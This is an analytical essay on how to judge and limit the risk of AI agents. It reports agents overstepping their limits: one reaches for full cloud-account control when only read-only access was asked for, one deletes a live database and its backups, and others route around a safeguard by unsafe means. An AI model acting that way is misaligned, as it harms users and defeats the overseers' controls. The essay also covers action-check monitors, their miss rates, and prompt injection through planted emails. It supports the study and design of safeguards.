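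The number of blocks is poor evidence of how much danger the check prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, and treats this as a sign that the check is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce at least one block in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions.

### Mistaking a sign of consent for consent

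In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes. The check might then treat that request as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the check treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

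When the check misses an error, it too has misread the user. It has to work out what the user meant from the same words that misled the agent, so the two are likely to fail on the same requests, much as separately written programs fail on the same difficult inputs. A deployer therefore can't estimate how many errors will get through on ambiguous requests by multiplying the agent's error rate by the check's 17% miss rate. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions to reduce these misses, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

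A check can avoid the problem only by never inferring consent, so that "clean up" never counts as permission to delete. Anthropic's instructions already partly follow this rule, since they treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A check that never inferred consent would block a lot of work that users plainly wanted. An early version that was given the agent's commands but not the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had clearly asked for.

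### Would a person do better?

A 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command. Few people seem to read that carefully. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its August figures.

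A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how the two overlapped:

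| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both auto mode and a tester, 943 would have been stopped instead of 937. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, well below their overall rate. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too, so adding a quick human approval step would have helped very little.

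The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This changes the rule for asking, which assumed that the user's answer would settle the matter. If the user catches only a share h of the agent's mistakes, a question is worth asking when

εhC > c.

If a misreading does 10,000 times as much harm as a question, the threshold rises from 0.01% to about 0.07% when h = 13.6%, and to 0.2% when h = 5%. Each unnecessary question makes the next one less useful, so an agent that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks only about deletions and payments.

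The experiment may make people look worse than they are. The testers had nothing to lose in a test environment, and someone guarding their own company's database would presumably pay more attention. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may suit an automatic check better than a case like "clean up the PR", which depends on what the user agreed to. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product, shortly before making that product the default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the testers could have been several times more careful and still done worse than the check.

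Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

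Even so, Anthropic continues to advise people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This fits the rule for asking, since such changes are few and a mistake in one can do harm that far outweighs a few minutes of attention. But a quick prompt may not get that attention, since the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Users seem more willing to object to a plan. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual commands, perhaps because a plan shows them what the agent thinks they want while they can still correct it.

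## What can be guaranteed even when a request is misread?

A plan protects the user only if someone spots the mistake in it, and an automatic check works only if it detects the danger. A deployer can also limit what the agent can do, so that a misreading does little harm even when nobody notices it. This is the cap on loss, L(a, t) ≤ B, where B is the largest loss any permitted action can cause a user. The cap holds however the agent interprets the request, even if it is following a stranger's planted instructions. To establish the cap, the deployer has to know what the tools can do, which is usually easier than knowing what every user means.

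B has to cover the whole loss, which may be larger than the amount paid. If an agent sends a $40 insurance premium to the wrong company, the user loses $40 and perhaps the insurance as well. Limits on an agent's actions also don't prevent losses caused by its failure to act.

### Narrow permissions

If an agent's mail credential allows it to read and archive but not to delete, the agent can't delete anything, even if it misreads "clean up" as a request to delete. This protection depends on the owner knowing what the credential allows. PocketOS's founder didn't know how much the company's token could do, and The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* quotes him saying that the hosting company gave no warning when it issued the token.

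Users also widen permissions without quite meaning to. Anthropic found that many users of its coding agent had approved all commands that start with "python", which effectively approves everything, since a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. An agent can widen permissions too. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the action check caught the agent trying to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

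Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that a small agent framework, the software between a model and its tools, lets through only the actions its policy allows. The proof treats the model as a procedure that might return any action, so it needs no assumption about how well the model behaves. It does assume that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework, and a bug in the operating system could break that assumption. The policy also has to be narrow, because if it permits "run any shell command", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions guarantees very little.

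### A $500 cap and a million users

Suppose a payment agent can spend at most $500 a day for each user. Then no user can lose more than $500 a day through its spending, whatever it misreads. But suppose a million people use the agent, and an update makes it read "settle my bills" as an order to pay every invoice in the inbox, including the fake ones. Their combined losses could reach $500 million in a day.

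An average would not reveal this risk. The table compares two agents that each have a 0.1% chance of misreading a given user on a given day and spend the full $500 when they do.

| | Users misread independently | All users misread together |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected | About 1,000 every day | All million, on one day in 1,000 |
| Average loss per day | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Loss on the worst day in 1,000 | About $550,000 | $500 million |

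The deployer can also cap the daily total. If ordinary payments come to $20 million a day, a rule that stops all payments once the day's total reaches $40 million reduces the worst day from $500 million to $40 million. But on an unusually busy day, perhaps when everyone's rent is due, the rule also stops payments that users wanted.

### Small actions that add up

An agent can cause a large loss without any single action breaking a rule. With a daily cap of $500, it can lose $15,000 in 30 days if nobody looks at the account. If it can use two payment services, each with a $500 daily cap, it can lose $1,000 a day. With a limit of 100 deletions per command, it can still empty a folder of 4,000 messages in 40 commands.

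Different kinds of action can also combine to cause harm. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send email, but it can leak a file by doing one after the other. Blocking actions one at a time may therefore achieve less than it seems to. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of customer-service agents in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the remaining tasks include some that the agents failed to finish, so they didn't necessarily all end in harm.

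A limit on total spending across all services, over the whole period that matters, can prevent overspending. Leaks are harder to prevent because the software has to track where information came from and where it is going.

### Previews and undo periods

A preview guarantees that the agent does nothing until the user approves the action. It prevents harm only if it shows what the action will really do and the user reads it. A preview that said "delete the old test copy" would have looked fine to the developer whose test folder contained links to 48,218 live files. The situation can also change after the user approves. If the user agrees to empty a folder and an important message arrives a minute later, the agent may delete that too, unless the approval covers a fixed list of messages.

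Versioned storage keeps earlier copies of a file, and an undo period delays the permanent effect of a deletion. Both let the user reverse a mistake, as long as the agent can't destroy the copies and the user notices in time. Suppose users notice 90% of wrong deletions within two days and 98% within 30 days. Extending the undo period from two days to 30 then cuts the share of wrong deletions that become permanent from 10% to 2%.

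Nobody can undo a leak once a stranger has read the file. Delaying outgoing email can help, but only if someone notices the mistake before the email is sent.

### Actions that no check may approve

Anthropic's action check now has a category of actions that it is designed never to approve, such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own rules, which apply even when their users ask for an exception.

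Consent no longer matters for actions in this category, so the check can't fail by mistaking a sign of consent for consent. But a language model still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category, and that depends on the details. For example, uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak, so the check now looks up whether the destination is public. The prohibition can still fail if the model misclassifies an action. Leaving out a delete button avoids this kind of failure because it doesn't depend on the model recognising anything.

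### Proving that the limits hold

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general way to prove that an AI system stays within limits. It has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

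The specification for the payment agent could be that no user's account loses more than $500 a day. The world model would then only have to describe what the payment service does with an order, including fees and repeated attempts. If the specification were that the agent never harms anyone, the world model would also have to describe people, which is much harder.

The proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that covers n steps, with a world model that has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

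(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1% per step, the guarantee falls to 37% over 1,000 steps, the same decay as for an agent that has to get every step right.

Proofs have become much easier to produce since 2024. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist in formal methods used AI agents on consumer subscriptions to build a system in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design, with some machine verification at every layer.

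World models have progressed less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called verifiable world models challenging to build, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents them as a vision for future research. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that a world model's safety can't be inferred from how accurately it predicts.

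Dalrymple's research programme at ARIA, a British public research agency, set out to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In late 2025 it dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for the work, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same abilities anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into verification tools and is starting with cybersecurity. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that Dalrymple has also said the science needed to make advanced AI reliable probably won't arrive in time, and that the next best thing is to control and mitigate the downsides.

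The work closest to a personal agent is by Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Before each tool call, the agent has to supply a proof that the user's contract will still hold afterwards. If s is the current state, i is the input to the tool and D is a model of what the tool can do, the agent must prove

C(s′) for every state s′ that D allows from s and i,

where C(s′) means that s′ complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is easy. The user doesn't have to trust the agent, but does have to trust the checker, the software that runs the calls and the models of what the tools can do.

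In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip on a budget of €2,000, including fees. It can make any number of payments of any size, provided it proves each time that the total stays within the budget. Small payments can't add up to more than the budget, because the contract limits the total and not each payment. When a planted email tells the agent to send the family's passport to a stranger, the call fails because the address isn't the consulate's, even if nothing recognises the email as an attack.

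The guarantee covers every agent, including a malicious one, as long as the tool models include everything the tools might do and the agent can act only through those tools. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked the mathematics by computer, but they leave open whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough for everyday use.

### Is a specification just another request?

Somebody has to write the specification, and it can be as wrong or incomplete as any request. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. The agent could then prove that every booking complies and still deliver a useless trip. With the budget in their main example, the family could lose €2,000, plus the €300 fee that the agency collects on completion.

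Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the key challenge for AI-written software is closing the intent gap, the distance between what people ask for and what a program precisely does. Language models don't yet close it reliably. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification, a point Ammann also makes.

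Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this, including that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They reply that many useful specifications don't need such concepts. For example, the specification for a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens needs only a list of them, not a theory of harm. Similarly, the rule "never permanently delete a message" doesn't require a definition of clutter. In the mailbox example, that rule would protect the 3% of users who would have lost $5,000 each, and would cost the other 97% about $2 each.

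This reply is convincing for harms visible in the action itself. Moon and Varshney similarly separate destructive file operations and irreversible payments from truthfulness. But if an agent pays the wrong plumber $300, the payment looks like a correct one, and only the user's intent makes it a mistake. No short list of prohibitions will catch it, though a spending cap will limit the loss.

Even simple prohibitions can have loopholes. A rule against deleting files doesn't stop an agent from overwriting one with a blank file. Still, a developer can write such a rule once and have many people look for loopholes, whereas users write new requests every day and nobody reviews them. But any loophole the reviewers miss is there for every user.

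### Probabilities instead of proofs

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (May 2026) argue in the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent needs three separate layers of protection. The first checks that the plan matches the user's intent and the relevant rules, the second that the agent may act in the current situation, and the third that each movement or operation is safe as it happens. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The first layer would reject a plan that disturbs residents during rest hours, the second would block a room where a medical procedure is under way, and the third would stop the robot when someone steps into the corridor.

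Each layer works with some probability, p₁, p₂ and p₃. Whatever the relationship between their failures, the chance that all three work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

The system is safe only if all three layers work. If each layer works 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time. That figure is higher when failures coincide, reaching 99% if all three layers fail in the same 1% of runs.

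Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together. That formula is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. In the case just described, it gives a minimum chance of avoiding failure of 100%, although the system fails 1% of the time. The error matters because Bensalem and colleagues expect such joint failures when several layers rely on the same language model.

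They also concede that nobody can derive any of the needed probabilities analytically for language-model agents, and that estimating them from data is an open problem. Each step of a run depends on the steps before it, so standard formulas for independent samples don't apply. The uncertainty grows with each layer added, and a new model requires new estimates. An error of four percentage points in one estimate changes the final figure by almost as much.

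For an agent that acts on requests, p₁ is the hardest of the three to estimate because it includes the chance that the agent has read the user correctly. The system can't be safer than p₁, however good the other two layers are, so a deployer who wants to show that it fails less than once in a million runs still needs about three million tests without a failure. The $500 cap doesn't depend on an estimate of p₁.

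## Which standard of risk suits which deployment?

Suppose an agent renews and cancels contracts for businesses. Each task saves $5 of staff time, but one task in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $20,000, for example because the agent cancels an insurance policy the business needed. Six common standards of risk give different answers about whether to use this agent. Net loss is the loss minus the $5 saved. The $10,000 threshold and the $500 limits are arbitrary, and a deployer would have to choose its own.

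| Standard | Test | This agent | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | E[saving − loss] > 0 | +$3 per task | Yes |
| Ceiling on the chance of serious harm | Pr(loss ≥ $10,000) ≤ 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Conditional value at risk | Mean net loss in the worst 0.1% of tasks ≤ $500 | About $1,995 | No |
| Worst case | Largest possible net loss ≤ $500 | $19,995 | No |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further safeguard would cost far more than the harm it prevents | Depends on which safeguards are left to add | Not yet clear |
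| No worse than the person replaced | Agent's expected loss ≤ the person's | $2 against $6, if the person errs three times as often | Yes |

### How the standards differ

The expected loss is $20,000/10,000 = $2 per task, which leaves $3 of the $5 saving. A large company that bears its own losses can rely on that figure. Over a million independent tasks, it has a 95% chance of between about 80 and 120 losses, which would cost roughly $2 million against savings of $5 million. It should worry most about whether its estimate of the failure rate is right, because at one failure in 4,000 tasks the expected value falls to zero, and an estimate could easily be off by that much. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 12,000 tests without a failure, and an agent that really fails once in 10,000 tasks has only a 30% chance of passing them all.

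By contrast, a small business that gives the agent 100 tasks a year saves $500 and runs a 1% risk of losing $20,000. If that loss would close the business, no later savings can make up for it.

The other standards treat rare losses in different ways. All three agents below save $5 per task and lose $2 on average.

| Agent's failures | Expected value | Chance of losing $10,000 or more | Mean net loss in the worst 0.1% | Worst case |
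|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000, once in 1,000 tasks | +$3 | None | $1,995 | $1,995 |
| $20,000, once in 10,000 tasks | +$3 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,995 | $19,995 |
| $200,000, once in 100,000 tasks | +$3 | 1 in 100,000 | $1,995 | $199,995 |

The ceiling rules out only the middle agent. The agent that can lose $200,000 still passes, because a ceiling limits how often serious losses happen but not how large they are. A deployer can fix this by setting several ceilings, with lower ones for more serious kinds of loss.

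Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean loss in the worst share α of cases. For the original agent and any α of at least 0.01%, it is

CVaR = [0.0001 × 19,995 + (α − 0.0001) × (−5)] / α = 2/α − 5 dollars.

With α = 0.1%, a tenth of those worst tasks lose $19,995 and the rest gain $5, so the mean loss is $1,995. With α = 1%, the mean loss is $195. At 100% it is −$3, which is the expected gain of $3, and at 0.01% it is the worst-case loss of $19,995. CVaR therefore lets a deployer choose a point between the average and the worst case, but the result depends largely on α. CVaR is also hard to measure. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and the estimated CVaR would then be a gain of $5.

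Comparing the agent with a person changes the expected value too. The +$3 figure counts every loss as new. But if an employee would otherwise have done the task, at an expected loss of $6, switching to the agent saves $5 of time and reduces expected losses by $4, for a gain of $9.

The comparison has to include the size of the errors. Suppose the employee errs three times as often but always notices before the damage passes $2,000. The employee's expected loss is then at most 60 cents per task, and the agent's is more than three times as high.

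### Hidden losers on both sides

If a million people each give the agent one task, about 999,900 of them gain $5 and about 100 lose $19,995. The average gain is $3, but the 100 people who lose money aren't compensated by the others' gains.

A deployer can largely solve this by refunding every loss. Refunds cost $2 per task on average, so charging each user $2 covers them and leaves everyone $3 ahead. This works only if victims notice their losses and money can make up for them, which it can't for a leaked medical record. The deployer also needs enough money to refund everyone if one bad update hits them all on the same day.

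Strict standards can also do harm. Suppose people do this work now and make the same $20,000 mistake three times as often as the agent, or about 300 times in a million tasks. A regulator that bans the agent for exceeding a limit of one mistake in 100,000 tasks accepts those 300 losses instead of the agent's 100. The limit protects nobody in this case, because people are the only alternative and they exceed it by even more. A ban could still be worthwhile if it pushed the developer to fix the agent quickly.

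A worst-case standard is even harder to meet. A business that accepts no chance of a $20,000 mistake can't let an AI or an employee cancel contracts.

Deployers often respond to strict standards by making the agent ask before every task. If each question costs $3 of the user's time and always prevents the loss, asking lowers the expected value per task from $3 to $2. If users catch only about one dangerous action in seven, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the expected value drops to under 30 cents, and the business still loses $20,000 nearly as often as before.

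### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

People who want a strict numerical risk limit for AI often borrow one from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying large aircraft, sets tiered limits on risk.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: passengers are uncomfortable | About 1 in 1,000 |
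| Major: passengers are distressed, possibly injured | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many people die, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a budget of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking every possible failure against a shared budget was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

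10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but an aircraft with 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure, each at the limit, would average one catastrophic failure per ten million hours. The FAA also states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

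An agent's deployer could use the same method with a different number. Suppose a payment service makes ten million payments a year and will accept one ruinous mistake a year. If its engineers identify ten ways such a mistake could happen, they would limit each to one in 100 million payments. No feasible test could confirm a rate that low.

Besides setting limits on probability, aviation requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. At PocketOS, an agent with one badly scoped token deleted the live database and its ordinary backups with a single command. A no-single-failure rule would have prohibited that arrangement without anyone having to estimate how often agents misread things.

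The FAA also considers it currently infeasible to calculate the probability of errors by crews or maintenance workers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the aviation software standard DO-178C warns against treating its levels of rigour as failure rates. Aviation's numerical probabilities mostly concern failures that engineers can model statistically, such as a worn-out part. A misread request is more like a pilot's error or a software fault, so the design rules are probably a better model for agents than the one-in-a-billion figure.

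### Industrial safety and the price of a safeguard

IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, sets four levels for protective systems. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shut-off, the weakest level allows it to fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed. The strictest allows between one failure in 100,000 and one in 10,000, according to the table reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. (Rabanser and colleagues give the strictest level as below one in 100,000, which is tighter than that table.)

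An action check is also a protective system that matters only when something goes wrong. Anthropic's check let through 11% of dangerous commands in its later test, which would narrowly miss even the standard's weakest level. The comparison is loose, because the standard requires much more than a good test result and real dangerous commands may differ from the ones tested. Still, it suggests that an action check is far from what a chemical plant's operators would accept as their main line of defence.

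British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and mostly avoids setting a fixed numerical limit. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the test to a 1949 court judgment. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer would therefore not have to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but would have to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

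As a formula, the employer must adopt a measure unless

cost > k × expected harm prevented.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses k = 1. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained how inspectors should judge sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals. In that guidance, k starts at 1 and rises with the initial risk. It mentions a suggested maximum of 10 but states that nobody had settled how k should rise in between.

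The same guidance sets two limits on the yearly risk of death, one much lower than the other. Above the higher limit, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Below the lower limit, following established good practice is generally enough. This scheme began with nuclear power, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to other industries.

Now suppose the contract agent's deployer can add a check that costs $3 per task and stops 90% of the losses, which prevents $1.80 of expected loss. A deployer that cares only about expected value would reject the check because it lowers the gain from $3 to $1.80. With k = 2, the deployer has to add it, because the prevented loss counts as $3.60, more than the check costs. With k = 10, the deployer would have to pay up to $18 for the same protection. That is more than the agent saves, so the deployer would do better to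 stop using the agent.

HSE designed these factors for deaths and injuries, and a business that risks only its own money has little reason to use a k above 1. A higher k makes more sense when the losses fall on customers who had no say.

ALARP still allows accidents because, as HSE puts it, the only way to eliminate an activity's risk entirely is to stop the activity. One company's unusually high standard also doesn't automatically bind everyone else. Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. Agents are too new to have much established practice, and for new technology HSE weighs each measure's cost against its benefit. A two-day undo period on deletions, for example, costs very little, so a hosting company would struggle to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

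### What the EU asks for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. Providers must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify a failure rate or a cost test.

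Taken literally, "as possible" is stricter than ALARP, since "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible" under the 1949 judgment. A court probably wouldn't take it that literally, because the same article requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, and Article 9 requires providers to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users.

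*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's accuracy and robustness duties fit agents badly. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, which many of an agent's tasks don't have. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency against fairness and local priorities. Robustness fits better, but the Act mainly addresses technical faults, with remedies such as backup systems and automatic shutdown. A backup that takes over when a component crashes won't help when an agent cancels the wrong insurance policy, because nothing has crashed.

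They also point out that the companies deploying an agent have few duties relevant to its performance beyond monitoring it and keeping logs. This seems like the most serious gap, since deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, which determine how much harm a misreading can cause.

Many agents may fall outside Article 15. It covers systems intended for listed uses, such as the administration of justice or access to education, and safety components of certain regulated products. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes such uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

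### Trading the best case against the worst

A deployer might care about both how much an agent could help and how much it could hurt. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, model this trade-off for someone who doesn't know whether an AI shares their goals. They score a decision as

(1 − η) × best-case payoff + η × worst-case payoff,

where η, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. It measures caution and need not equal the probability that the AI is hostile.

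In the main example, a treatment helps some patients and harms others. Each patient it helps counts as +1, each patient it harms as −1, and each untreated patient as 0. The designer knows what share of a group would benefit but not which patients. The AI can use further information to identify those patients. In the best case it treats the patients who benefit, and in the worst case it deliberately treats those who don't.

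Suppose 400 of 900 patients would benefit from treatment, and the designer gives the AI unlimited information and lets it choose 400 patients to treat. In the best case, it treats the 400 who would benefit, and the result is +400. In the worst case, it treats 400 of the other 500, and the result is −400. Letting it treat fewer patients shrinks both figures equally. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, in general, when the AI has unlimited information, each unit of possible gain comes with one unit of possible loss, and limiting the number of treatments can't improve that ratio.

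Limiting the information can do this. Suppose the designer lets the AI treat only 150 patients and gives it only data that may identify patients who are certain to benefit but can never single out a group in which fewer than a third would benefit.

| | Best case | Worst case | Score with η = 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited information, 400 treated | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Limited information, 150 treated | +150 | −50 | +25 |
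| No AI, nobody treated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a hostile AI now has to help 50 of the 150 patients it treats. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss instead of equal to it, so a fairly cautious designer who would have rejected the AI before can use it.

The model also implies that a cautious designer should rely on the AI only in groups where the decision without it is close to a toss-up. If 44% of young patients, 70% of middle-aged patients and 10% of the oldest would benefit from a treatment, a designer who grows more cautious stops using the AI for the oldest first and for the young last.

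The result applies less well to an agent that misreads a request, because the model assumes a hostile AI that knows exactly who will be harmed and seeks them out, while a confused agent does damage more or less by accident. Withholding information from a confused agent could cause more misreadings, because it needs context to work out what the user meant. The model fits prompt injection much better, since an attacker who takes over an inbox agent will use whatever the agent can read to find the most valuable messages.

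### Matching the standard to the action

| Deployment | Fitting standard | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | Expected value | Reversibility: a draft does nothing until someone uses it |
| Editing versioned code | Expected value | Reversibility: the user can restore the earlier version |
| Personal email | Worst case for sending and deleting | Exposure to hostile text: strangers write much of what the agent reads |
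| Payments | CVaR for each user, plus a cap on the daily total | Who bears the loss: usually a customer who can't spread it over many payments |
| Production systems | ALARP, plus a ban on designs where one mistake destroys both data and backups | Number of users: one command can affect all of them |
| Clinical orders | No worse than the clinician, at every level of severity | Who bears the loss: a patient, who can't undo a dose |

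Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. This supports judging agents by average accuracy when they write drafts or versioned code, provided someone checks the output.

For email, limits on the agent's actions are more reliable than a ceiling on the chance of harm, because nobody can establish that chance when an attacker chooses the wording. For example, the agent might need approval before it writes to a new address, and might have no way to delete anything permanently. Users will sometimes find these limits annoying, and they could make the agent hardly worth having for someone who writes to strangers all day.

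The payments row would change if the provider refunded every mistake. The provider could then judge the agent by expected value, as an insurer would, and would need the daily cap mainly to survive a day when many payments go wrong together.

Clinical orders are the hardest case. A fixed ceiling on risk could rule out an agent that makes fewer fatal errors than the doctors it assists. But comparing average error rates could lead a hospital to approve an agent that avoids hundreds of trivial mistakes and adds a few deadly ones. Comparing the agent with clinicians separately for minor, serious and fatal errors avoids both problems. Fatal errors are rare, however, so a hospital would need a great many cases to compare their rates.

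A single product can fall into several rows, so the standard should depend on the action. A coding agent, for example, is in the second row when it edits files and in the fifth when it releases them to customers.
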